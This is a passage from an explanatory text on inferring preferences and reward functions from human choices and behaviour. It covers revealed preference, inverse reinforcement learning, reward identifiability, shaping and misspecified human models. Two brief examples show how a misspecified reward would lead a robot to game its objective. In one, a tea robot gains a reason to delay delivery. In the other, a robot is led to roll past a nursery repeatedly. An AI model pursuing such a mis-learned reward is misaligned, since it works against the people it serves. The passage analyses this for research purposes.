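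Afriat's theorem, published in 1967, shows that only contradictions of this kind can prevent a utility function from explaining a person's purchases. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, states it for a finite record in which the person spends the whole budget each time. Some increasing utility function explains the record if and only if the record satisfies the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference. The axiom forbids any loop of purchases in which the person could each time have afforded the next bundle in the loop, and at least once could have bought it for less than they spent.

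The theorem also shows how to build the function. The record satisfies the axiom exactly when we can find a number φ(k) and a positive number λ(k) for each purchase k such that, for every pair of purchases k and s,

φ(s) ≤ φ(k) + λ(k) · (cost of s at k's prices − cost of k at k's prices).

Here φ(k) is the utility of bundle k, and λ(k) is the utility of an extra dollar when k was bought. A linear program can find these numbers or show that none exist. The utility of any other bundle x is then the smallest value, over all purchases k, of φ(k) + λ(k) · (cost of x at k's prices − cost of k at k's prices).

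For Ana's original purchases, we can set the utility of the June bundle to 0 and both values of λ to 1. The inequalities then allow the May bundle any utility from 20 to 70. Suppose we want to predict whether she would prefer two tickets and three meals to the May bundle. The formula gives the new bundle a utility of 50 whether we set the May bundle's utility to 30 or 60, so we predict that she prefers the new bundle in the first case and the May bundle in the second. Both utility functions fit her purchases perfectly. Krishnamurthy therefore recommends reporting the whole set of functions that fit, and considers a single estimate of little use.

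He applies the test to radar, with a drone's manoeuvres in place of prices and the radar's responses in place of purchases, to see whether the radar behaves as if it were maximising a utility function. According to the theorem, if any increasing utility function explains a finite record of purchases, so does a concave one, meaning one that gives a mixture of two bundles at least the weighted average of their utilities. No amount of this kind of data can therefore show that a person's utility isn't concave. The exact test can fail because of a single careless purchase.

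### When more choices lead to the true preference

More purchases or choices usually shrink the set of functions that fit, but they don't always shrink it to the truth. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, look for conditions under which they do. In their setting an experimenter, Alice, asks a subject, Bob, to choose between pairs of options, and after each batch she picks any preference that fits all his answers. Apart from a technical condition on the set of options, her picks converge to Bob's preference if:

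- Her questions eventually come as close as we like to every possible option, and cover every pair of the options she uses.
- Every candidate preference is locally strict. If x is at least as good as y, there are options arbitrarily close to x and y for which the preference is strict, so there are no thick regions of indifference.
- The set of candidates is closed, so that a sequence of candidates can't converge to something outside the set.

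Chambers and colleagues show what can go wrong without the last condition. Suppose Bob chooses between amounts from 0 to 1 and always prefers more, and Alice has asked only about positive amounts. A utility function that starts at 1 for an amount of zero, falls to 0 at some amount smaller than any she has asked about, and then climbs back to 1 fits every answer, yet it rates getting nothing as highly as getting the full amount. Further questions push the dip closer to zero but never remove it. More generally, if Alice allows all locally strict preferences, she can keep choosing ones that fit perfectly but get closer and closer to total indifference. Assuming that Bob prefers more of every good, together with a weak form of transitivity, is enough to prevent this.

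Bob can also make mistakes, in which case Alice picks the candidate that contradicts the fewest of his choices. Chambers and colleagues prove that her picks still converge if she draws the questions at random and Bob is more likely than not to follow his preference on each one. She doesn't need to know how his errors depend on the options, whereas the Bradley-Terry model assumes a specific form for that relationship.

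*Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that recovering the preference still doesn't guarantee recovering the utility. Ana's utilities for her four evenings were 0, 0.2, 0.7 and 1, but 5, 5.0002, 5.0007 and 5.001 represent the same preferences over lotteries. An analyst who chose a flatter version after each batch of data would end up with a constant function, even if every version ranked the lotteries correctly. The analyst can prevent this by working with amounts of money, where more is known to be better, and fixing the utility of the lowest amount at 0 and of the highest at 1. The utilities then converge whenever the preferences do.

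An estimated utility function can converge slowly to the true one. For choices between bundles of d goods, one error bound in *Recovering Utility* shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2d)), where n is the number of choices. Halving this bound takes 4^d times as many choices, which is 16 times as many for two goods and 256 times as many for four. The bound covers the worst case over a broad class of utility functions, and a model with only a few unknown weights would usually need far fewer choices.

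### Decisions under uncertainty

People also reveal what they value through the mistakes they are willing to risk. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, use the example of an emergency doctor who decides whether to treat each patient for a heart attack. Inverse decision theory recovers how the doctor weighs the mistake of treating a healthy patient against the mistake of missing a heart attack.

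Let c be the loss from treating a healthy patient and 1 − c the loss from missing a heart attack, scaled to sum to 1. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treatment has an expected loss of c(1 − q), and sending the patient home has an expected loss of (1 − c)q. Treatment is better when q is at least c. A doctor who thinks a missed heart attack is nine times as bad as unnecessary treatment has c = 0.1 and treats anyone whose risk is 10% or more.

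We can infer c from the doctor's decisions. For each patient, we calculate the risk q from the information the doctor had and note whether the doctor treated the patient. If the doctor treated everyone with a risk of 12% or more and nobody with a risk of 8% or less, c lies between 0.08 and 0.12.

Uncertainty is essential for inferring preferences here. If tests had settled every diagnosis before the doctor decided, q would always be 0 or 1, and every value of c between them would lead to the same decisions. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine this person, so the decision can't be used to infer how a government weighs freedom against public health. The decision about a traveller with some symptoms and no test result is more informative, because governments with different priorities might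 decide differently.

To estimate c to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

ln(2/δ) / (p · ε)

decisions, where p measures how densely the cases cluster around the threshold. If patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p = 1, and 185 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the number rises to 1,845. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

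The doctor doesn't have to be ideal. Suppose she looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. If we know this, we can calculate the risk from those two measurements alone, and the same number of decisions is enough. If we don't know which information she ignores, we may have to work that out as well. Recovery is still possible under an extra smoothness condition, but halving the error then takes up to about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many.

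The method requires the observer to know how likely each diagnosis was given the evidence, which Laidlaw and Russell concede is rarely the case in practice. A doctor who overestimates everyone's risk would look like one who especially dreads missing a heart attack. The method also assumes that the doctor minimises expected loss, and Allais's problems show that people don't always choose that way.

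### Behaviour over time

Many actions matter mainly for what they make possible later. Inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward function from such behaviour. Its inputs are a list of states, the actions available in each, a model of where each action leads, and a record of what the person did.

A gridworld, a standard test case, is a map of squares that a person moves around. In one with three squares in a row, the person moves to a neighbouring square or stays put on each turn, and receives the reward of the square they are on. Each turn of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. In this example, the person walks to the right-hand square and stays there, wherever they start.

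Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They start from the assumption that the person acts optimally, so every observed action must lead to at least as much future reward as any alternative. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, write the condition as

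(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every alternative action a.

Here r lists each state's reward, γ is the discount factor (0.9 in the example), I is the identity matrix, and P* and Pₐ contain the probabilities of moving between states under the observed action and the alternative. Multiplying r by (I − γP*)⁻¹ gives the total discounted reward from each starting state.

In the three-square world, this reduces to two requirements. The right square's reward must be at least as large as the middle one's, and the left square's reward can be at most 0.9 times the right one's plus 0.1 times the middle one's. Rewards of 0, 0 and 1, from left to right, satisfy both requirements, but so do 0.5, 0.5 and 1, or three zeros. More data of the same kind may not remove this ambiguity.

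Among the candidate rewards, Ng and Russell prefer those that make the observed actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin and that are zero in most states. They add up the margins, subtract a penalty λ times the total size of the rewards, and maximise the result within fixed limits. With limits of −1 and 1 in the example, λ = 2 gives rewards of 0, 0 and 1. Setting λ = 1.5 gives 0, −1 and 1, which makes the middle square something to avoid, and λ = 3 gives three zeros. The person's behaviour is the same in all three cases, so the reward of the middle square here depends on the analyst's choice of λ.

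Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a 16-by-16 gridworld where each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction. The recovered rewards had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true ones (random rewards score about 0), and the best action under the recovered rewards was also the best under the true rewards in 94% of squares. But the algorithm's input was the optimal action for all 256 squares. A real record of behaviour covers only the places people went and includes their mistakes, and behaviour that strongly conflicts with optimality can leave a reward of zero everywhere as the only solution.

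Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for mistakes by making better actions more probable instead of certain. Let Q(s, a) be the total discounted reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The probability of the action is then

P(a | s, R) = e^(α·Q(s, a)) / Σ e^(α·Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all the actions b available in state s, and a larger α means more confidence in the person's ability to choose well. The probability of a reward function R given the record is proportional to its prior probability times the product of these terms over all observed actions.

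Suppose we know that one of the three squares has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, and each is equally likely to hold the reward. With α = 1, the probability that the person steps from the middle to the right is 0.63 if the reward is on the right, 0.22 if it is in the middle and 0.11 if it is on the left. If we see the person take that step, the right square has a 65% chance of holding the reward. If the person then stays there for a turn, the chance rises to 82%.

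With more states and continuous rewards, nobody can list all the candidates, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples. Their algorithm starts from a random reward function and proposes a small change, recalculating the best policy if the change has altered it. It then accepts or rejects the change depending on how probable the new function is relative to the old one. The average of the samples estimates the average of all candidate reward functions, weighted by probability. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy for this average has the lowest expected loss of any policy. They also show that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of theirs. When the person's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's method returns the most probable reward function under a prior that peaks sharply at zero.

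The formula for single actions has an odd consequence for whole routes. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. At the first junction the driver has two equally good options, so the route that branches off alone gets a probability of 50% and the other two get 25% each. Ziebart and colleagues avoid this by assigning probabilities to complete paths:

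P(path) = e^(θ·f(path)) / Z.

Here f(path) counts the path's features, such as miles of motorway or left turns, θ holds the reward weight of each feature, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal reward now have equal probability. This distribution has the highest entropy of all those that reproduce the average feature counts in the data, so it adds no further preference for some paths over others.

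Fitting raises the weight of a feature if people's paths contain more of it than the model predicts, and lowers the weight if they contain less. In the three-square world, a person who starts in the middle and takes two turns can follow seven paths. Suppose the only feature is the number of turns that end on the right square, and recorded paths average 1.5. A weight of 0 makes all seven paths equally likely and predicts an average of 0.57. A weight of 1 predicts 1.20 and a weight of 2 predicts 1.69, so the fitted weight is about 1.53. For larger problems, Ziebart and colleagues calculate these averages by working backwards from the possible end points and then forwards from the start, without listing every path. When actions have random outcomes, their formula is an approximation.

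They tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles. After training, the model predicted routes for 7,403 other trips from their start and end points. Its routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the drivers' actual routes, compared with 77.7% for the best version of the single-action model and 72.4% for a model that always picked the fastest route. The improvement over the single-action model is statistically significant but small. The test measures only prediction, because nobody knows the drivers' true utility. The model also gives all 25 drivers the same utility function.

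### Costs and assumptions

| Evidence | What someone has to collect | What the method assumes about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | Several answers for each outcome | Maximises expected utility, and answers hypothetical questions sincerely |
| Purchases | Prices and quantities on each occasion | Spends the whole budget, wants more of every good and makes no mistakes |
| Decisions under uncertainty | Each decision, and how likely each option was to be right | Minimises expected cost, judging the odds as the observer does |
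| Behaviour over time | Actions, and a model of where every action leads | Plans ahead for a fixed reward, either perfectly or with random errors |

Each answer collected by interview is expensive. *Societal preference values for advanced melanoma health states* used trained interviewers and paid respondents in two countries. The taxi data came from more than 3,000 hours of ordinary driving and took no extra time from the drivers, but the model also needed a map with the features of over 300,000 road segments. Laidlaw and Russell add that people may judge a described option differently from one they experience, which is a reason to observe real decisions.

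An interviewer can set the probability in a gamble to the point where a person starts to hesitate, but someone watching a doctor has to wait for borderline patients to arrive. A compromise is to let the observer choose the situation and the person choose the actions. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this in a gridworld with mud, water and lava whose rewards are unknown. After each demonstration, the algorithm calculates which starting square would reveal most about the three rewards, and the expert is asked to start the next demonstration there.

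## What unlimited data would still leave undetermined

Some ambiguity remains even with unlimited data and a correct choice model. In the three-square world, watching a person walk to the right-hand square, however many times, could not tell us whether the rewards are 0, 0 and 1 or 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how we want to use the recovered function.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) formalises what unlimited data leaves undetermined. It treats a data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data it would produce in unlimited quantity, such as the probability of each action in each state. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂). A learning algorithm can at best find the right group, and which member it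 returns depends on the algorithm's design.

A use is a second function g, which takes a reward function and returns what we want from it, such as the best policy. The data are good enough for that use if, for all R₁ and R₂,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Every member of the group then gives the same result, so it doesn't matter which one we have. For example, Ana's choices among her four evenings are enough to pick her best evening, but not to choose between a guaranteed dinner and a gamble on the concert.

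### Potential shaping

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to change a reward function that never changes the best policy. We give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential (not the Gaussian Φ of Thurstone's model), and set

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where a is the action, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. States that end the task must have a potential of zero.

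Suppose Ana is either at home or in the park, and each turn she stays or walks to the other place. She dislikes the walk there and enjoys being in the park. With γ = 0.9, a potential of 0 for home and 10 for the park gives:

| Move | True reward | Amount added | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk to the park | −1 | 9 | 8 |
| Stay in the park | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Walk home | 0 | −10 | −10 |

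Going by the shaped rewards, Ana seems to love the walk and get nothing from the park itself. But if she starts at home, walks to the park and stays there, her true total is −1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 8, and her shaped total is also 8, all of it from the first step. This happens because the amount subtracted on each turn cancels the amount added on arriving in that state the turn before. Only the potential of the starting state remains, so shaping lowers the total of every course of action from s by Φ(s) and leaves the differences between them unchanged. A robot could plan Ana's day just as well with the shaped rewards, but a psychologist who read them as a list of what she enjoys would be wrong.

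Giving every state the same potential k adds (γ − 1)k to the reward at every step, so in a task that never ends, adding a constant to the reward is a case of shaping. In a task that can end, the constant matters. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that reward functions differing by a constant can have different best policies, even though people's comparisons would be identical under both. The comparisons are identical if the two clips of behaviour have the same length, because the constant adds the same amount to each. But if Ana's tea robot loses 1 for each minute it waits, adding 2 per minute to its reward would turn that loss into a gain of 1, giving the robot a reason to put off delivering the tea.

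### Redistribution across next states

Another kind of ambiguity arises when an action can have more than one result. Rolling past the nursery gives Ana an average reward of −8. Suppose that the baby wakes half the time, and that her true reward is −16 if it wakes and 0 if it stays asleep. The average would be the same if the reward were −8 in both cases, or 0 if the baby wakes and −16 if it stays asleep. A robot that maximises expected reward behaves identically under all three.

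Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution. It covers any change that preserves the expected immediate reward of every action:

E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)] for every s and a,

where S′ is the random next state.

### What each kind of data determines

The table lists, for each kind of data, the changes to a reward function that even an unlimited amount of that data would not reveal, according to theorems by Skalse and colleagues. Rewards for events that cannot happen in the environment are also undetermined in every row.

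| Unlimited data | Changes the data cannot detect | Enough to find a best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| Noisily rational behaviour | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of stretches of behaviour | Multiplying all rewards by a positive number; in some environments, any change that keeps their order and their zeros | Not always |
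| Noisy comparisons of stretches of behaviour | None | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole courses of action | Shaping that gives all starting states the same potential | Yes |
| Choices between gambles over whole courses of action | The same shaping, and multiplying by a positive number | Yes |

The first row assumes that we see what the person does in every state, and that the person takes every optimal action at least sometimes. Without the second condition, a reward of zero everywhere would fit any behaviour. Even when both conditions hold, the sizes of the rewards are largely undetermined. If Ana always walks to the park and stays, leaving it must be worse than staying, but we can't tell whether it is worse by 1 or by 1,000.

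Noisily rational behaviour narrows this down, because the frequency of Ana's mistakes shows how much they cost her. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly what remains. They assume that a person maximises reward plus a bonus, with weight λ, for keeping their choices varied. Let π(a|s) be the observed probability of action a in state s. For any numbers v(s) we like, one per state, the reward

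R(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · (average of v over the next states)

produces exactly the observed behaviour, and no other rewards do. Counting shows why. Ana's example has four rewards, but her behaviour supplies only two independent numbers, the probability of staying at home and the probability of staying in the park. Two numbers remain free, one for each state.

The last column shows that nearly every kind of data is enough to act well if the environment stays the same, even though an infinite family of reward functions may fit the data. This result assumes that people discount the future exponentially, by the same factor at each step. Behavioural research suggests that they instead discount hyperbolically, with a steep drop for short delays and a shallower one for long delays. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse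 and Abate) shows that when agents don't discount exponentially, their behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to find the best policy.

### Why mistakes are informative

Noiseless comparisons are the one source that can fail, because if Ana never makes a mistake, her answers usually give only the order of the options. Order is not enough when an action is a gamble. Some environments do allow noiseless comparisons to measure size. If Ana is exactly indifferent between one large treat now and a small treat both now and next turn, the large treat must be worth 1.9 times the small one (with γ = 0.9). But the environment may not contain such a coincidence.

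With Bradley-Terry noise, the log odds of Ana's choices give the difference in reward between the options she compares. If she compares a single step with doing nothing, that difference is the reward of the step itself, so the data in the fourth row of the table determine even the zero point. Few labelling projects, however, ask people to compare a clip with an empty one. If people compare only whole courses of action, some reward shaping again goes undetected.

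We can estimate the size of the utility gaps only because Ana's mistakes become rarer as the gap widens, at a rate we know in advance. If her choices responded twice as sharply to utility as we assumed, the true gaps would be half as large as our estimates. If she instead pressed the wrong button one time in ten whatever the options were, the better option's win rate would be 90% in every pair, and we could recover only the order of the options.

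If we know nothing about the noise, we may be unable to recover the order of the options either. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) explain in *Time Will Tell* that choosing x more than half the time doesn't show that a person prefers x, because the noise may be lopsided. Suppose that x feels better to Ana than y by 1 on 73% of occasions, and worse by 4 on the other 27%. She picks x 73% of the time, but on average she values y 0.35 more. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to her choices would put x ahead by about 1.

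Their remedy is to record response times, the signal that ResponseRank also uses. In the lopsided case, Ana's rare choices of y would be conspicuously quick, because the gap she feels on those occasions is larger. Let p be the probability of choosing x. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that x must have at least as high a utility as y if, at every time t,

(share of y choices made by t) ≤ p/(1 − p) × (share of x choices made by t).

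This holds for any noise distribution, but it requires many repetitions of the same choice and response times that reflect only the choice, unlike the crowdworkers' times in MultiPref.

When the noise is only partly known, asking people the right extra question can often supply the missing information. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that when some responses draw more variable reactions than others, pairwise data can't separate utility from noise, but data on how often each response clears two fixed thresholds can. For example, if a response with Gaussian noise clears a threshold of 0 on 97.7% of occasions and a threshold of 1 on 84.1%, its average must be 2 and its standard deviation 1. Pairwise data is also insufficient when the errors on different options are correlated in an unknown way, but *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) shows that asking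 people to pick the best of three options is enough. When the link between utility and choice is unknown, the algorithm in *Sign-SZPO* (2025) trains a policy using only estimates of which of two policies is better, not by how much.

### A reward that fits one environment and fails in another

The reassuring column of the table applies only while the environment stays the same. Suppose Ana lays a carpet in the hallway, and the chance of waking the baby falls from 50% to 10%. Under her true reward, passing the nursery now reduces the reward by 1.6 on average, so the hallway route scores 10 − 2 − 1.6 = 6.4, compared with 5 for the garden route. A robot that had learned a fixed reward of −8 for passing the nursery would still take the garden route, with a regret of 1.4.

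Other rewards in the same group do worse. One gives −43 if the baby wakes and +27 if it sleeps. Without the carpet it averages −8, so it fits the old behaviour perfectly. With the carpet it averages +20, which would give the robot a reason to roll past the nursery as often as it could.

The transfer theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. For any choice of numbers L(s, a), one for each state and action, some reward function fits the behaviour in the old environment exactly as well as the true one, yet has an average reward of L(s, a) in the new environment wherever the two environments' transition probabilities differ. To find such a function, the proof solves two linear equations for each of these states and actions. One equation fixes the average reward over the possible next states under the old probabilities, and the other fixes it under the new ones. The equations always have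 a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

The theorem covers anything we can calculate from the expected total reward of each action, which includes all behaviour, optimal or noisy. It doesn't cover comparisons in which people see what actually happened. Someone who compares a clip in which the baby wakes with one in which it stays asleep gives evidence about each result separately.

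It is also a worst case, because it allows rewards of any size. If the carpet had lowered the chance of waking the baby only from 50% to 49%, an average of +20 would require rewards of −1,408 for waking the baby and 1,392 for not waking it. If we know that every reward lies between −20 and 20, this one-percentage-point change can shift the average by at most 0.4.

The theorem assumes that reward may depend on the next state. If reward depends only on the current state and the action, redistribution is impossible and the theorem no longer applies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier analyses, including that of Cao and colleagues, used this narrower form, and argue that it misses important structure. The broader form seems right for Ana, who minds the baby waking, not the rolling itself. If we instead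 made "baby awake" a state with its own reward, shaping could move part of the penalty between that state and the step before it, so the ambiguity would return.

Shaping can also spoil transfer under the narrower form. Suppose an algorithm records the shaped rewards from the park example as rewards for actions, with 8 for setting out from home. Then a flood blocks the path, so anyone who sets out ends up back at home. Ana should stay home under her true reward, but the recovered reward makes it optimal to set out every turn. Each attempt lowers her true total by 1, for a total regret of 10. The 8 included credit for reaching the park, which she no longer does. If the algorithm had attached that credit to the arrival instead of the action, the shaping would have been harmless in any environment.

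### Combining data sources and environments

Two data sources together leave less ambiguity than either alone if each rules out some utility functions that the other allows. But most kinds of data from a single environment rule out much the same functions, so adding a second environment usually helps more than adding a second kind of data.

For example, while the flood blocks the path, Ana ends up at home whether she stays in or sets out, so only the immediate rewards affect her choice. With λ = 1, she would stay in 73% of the time under her true reward but set out more than 99.9% of the time under the shaped reward, so watching her during the flood rules out the shaped reward. Her choices on dry days show how being in the park compares with being at home. Together with her choices during the flood, they determine all four rewards up to a constant.

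Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are generally enough to identify a reward up to a constant if they differ sufficiently. Two people with the same reward are also enough if their discount factors are suitably different. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned this into a test that a computer can run in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action a, we write the matrices I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ side by side, where γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors and T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ hold the transition probabilities in the two environments. We then stack the results for all the actions. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1. Rolland and colleagues tried this on random environments with 18 states and five actions, and all 100 attempts passed.

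Some rewards cannot be identified however many environments we observe. If Ana enjoys sunshine but can't influence the weather, a bonus for sunny days is the same whatever she does, so her choices can't reveal it. Rolland and colleagues prove that any variable that evolves independently of the person's actions and of everything else prevents full identification of the reward. In their finance example, a firm's productivity fluctuates by itself, and two environments gave a rank of 552 when identification needed 799. But knowing that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and investment) was enough to recover it exactly.

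Data can support correct predictions without identifying a unique utility function. In a gridworld with wind, behaviour under four different wind patterns was enough to find the best policy under any other pattern, although the reward remained ambiguous. Similarly, the ambiguity about how Ana values sunshine would matter only if the recovered function were used to choose actions that change the weather.

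The rank test assumes that we know each person's policy exactly, and it can mislead badly when we have only estimates. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants to be in one of two states, but actions have no effect on the next state in the first environment and almost none in the second. The two environments pass the test, yet a reward with its sign reversed, which favours the wrong state, fits the observed behaviour in both almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions do matter, following the reversed reward loses about 4.8, when staying in the better state forever is worth 10. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how different the environments are, based on angles between the sets of shaping changes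 each one permits. They prove that a reward learned from two sufficiently different environments works in any other, up to an error that shrinks as the fit improves.

That makes the choice of environments important, especially when demonstrations are hard to obtain. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which an expert first demonstrates the task in every available environment. The algorithm then repeatedly picks the environment where behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In the paper's experiments, it learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. The method's guarantees assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action, through features known in advance, which rules out redistribution.

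## Errors from a wrong model of how people choose

The usual choice models treat people's mistakes as random, but many human mistakes follow a pattern. People give too much weight to the near future, misjudge odds and overlook options. If Ana often misses the last bus because she underestimates the walk to the stop, a researcher using a model that allows only for random mistakes will conclude that she doesn't much mind missing it.

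### Why the fit needs a model of mistakes

The AI researcher Paul Christiano isolates the difficulty in what he calls the easy goal inference problem. We have unlimited computing power and a table of what Ana would do after any sequence of observations, and we must find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. Christiano considers even this version wide open, although observing Ana further would add nothing to the table.

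A machine with the table could imitate Ana perfectly, including her mistakes. To do better than she does, it would need a model of her mistakes to determine which parts of her behaviour to discard. Predictive accuracy is little help in choosing that model, because "Ana wants to catch the bus but misjudges the distance" and "Ana likes walking home at night" can predict the same behaviour yet call for opposite kinds of help.

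Christiano accepts that a simple error model is good enough in narrow domains, such as driving somewhere, but doubts it would work for designing a city or running a company. He suspects that describing how people fall short of their goals is no easier than describing human behaviour completely.

### Why simplicity is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that choosing the simplest of the explanations that fit a person's behavior equally well is not enough to infer an irrational person's preferences. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

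Without restrictions on the planner, every reward function is compatible with every policy, because p could be a rule that returns π whatever the reward. A machine given only Ana's policy therefore can't rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret.

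Preferring simple pairs might seem to exclude such contrived planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, and they identify three absurd pairs that are about as simple as any compatible pair can be:

- Ana values nothing, and her planner produces π for any reward.
- Ana gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
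- Ana gets −1 for doing whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The proof compares the complexity of each pair with that of the policy π. A short piece of code can produce π by applying the planner to the reward, so π can be at most slightly more complex than any compatible pair. A few more lines of code turn π into any of the absurd pairs, so none of them can be much more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

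A fourth, more troubling construction reverses the signs of both the planner and the reward. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that maps each reward function R to the policy p gives for −R. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. If the sensible account is that Ana wants to catch the bus and plans fairly well, the reversed account is that she wants to miss it and plans fairly badly. The two accounts differ by two minus signs, so they are almost equally complex.

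The theorem depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the theorem to languages that can express basic operations briefly. They also argue, without proof, that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. A full account of Ana's biases would include, for instance, how much an irrelevant number changes the price she would pay for chocolate, and why it changes the price of wine less. People also disagree about which choices are rational, including in Allais's problems. The sign reversal doesn't depend on this conjecture, because even if the sensible pair were the simplest, its opposite would be almost as simple.

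Watching Ana in more environments resolves much of the ambiguity that remains when the choice model is correct, but it doesn't necessarily help here. We need assumptions about her reward or her planner that observation can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and note that people must share some of them, because they often agree about who is being irrational. The Bradley-Terry model already includes one of them, that people choose the better of two options more often than not, which excludes the reversed Ana. The theorem shows that we can't recover preferences without some assumption about mistakes, but not how accurate that assumption has to be.

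### How much a small error can cost

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study that question in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They suppose that a list of numbers θ describes the reward and that an analyst finds the θ under which the assumed model makes the recorded actions most probable. They measure the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the behaviour the model predicts for the same reward.

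Their first theorem covers tasks in which actions vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model, any dataset and any divergence above zero, there could be a person whose behavior stays within that divergence of the model but for whom the squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible. This holds even if every recorded action is the one this person was most likely to take.

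Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a person who picks a number a between 0 and 1 and receives the reward a^θ · (1 − a)^(1−θ). Someone with θ near 0 prefers low numbers, and someone with θ near 1 prefers high ones. If the only recorded choice is 0.9, the standard model of noisy rationality suggests that θ is close to 1. But suppose that people with θ below 0.001 are a billion times as likely as that model predicts to pick a number in a tiny window around 0.9. Then the same choice is strong evidence that θ is below 0.001. If the window is a trillionth of a unit wide, this quirk affects fewer than one choice in a thousand, and the divergence is only about 0.01.

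Nobody is likely to behave like this. The construction puts the quirk exactly where the data happen to fall, and the person almost never picks 0.9001 despite a strong attraction to 0.9. Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that behaviour is strongly log-concave in θ. This means that as θ changes, the logarithm of each action's probability curves downward at a rate of at least c. They then prove that

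expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × divergence,

where the divergence is now an average over the situations the person actually gets into, and the expectation is over datasets. Since the bound applies to the squared error, halving the typical error may require a model with a quarter of the divergence.

The multiplier 2/c grows quickly as the largest possible utility gap increases. For a Bradley-Terry choice in which θ is the utility gap, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better option. If gaps never exceed 1, c is about 0.2 and the multiplier is about 10. If gaps can reach 4, c falls to 0.018 and the multiplier rises to 113. A person who nearly always chooses the better option provides little evidence about the size of the gap, so a small error in the model can change the estimate a lot.

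Hong and colleagues defend log-concavity as natural by arguing that making chocolate more rewarding should never make someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla. They also give a simple navigation problem where log-concavity fails. It can fail for more ordinary reasons too. Suppose Ana presses a random button 5% of the time. She then picks the worse of two options at least 2.5% of the time, however wide the gap in utility between them. As the gap grows, the logarithm of that probability levels off instead of continuing to curve downward, and log-concavity fails once gaps can exceed about 1.8. A Bradley-Terry fit that ignores her lapses would estimate a true gap of 1 as 0.94, but a true gap of 4 as 3.1.

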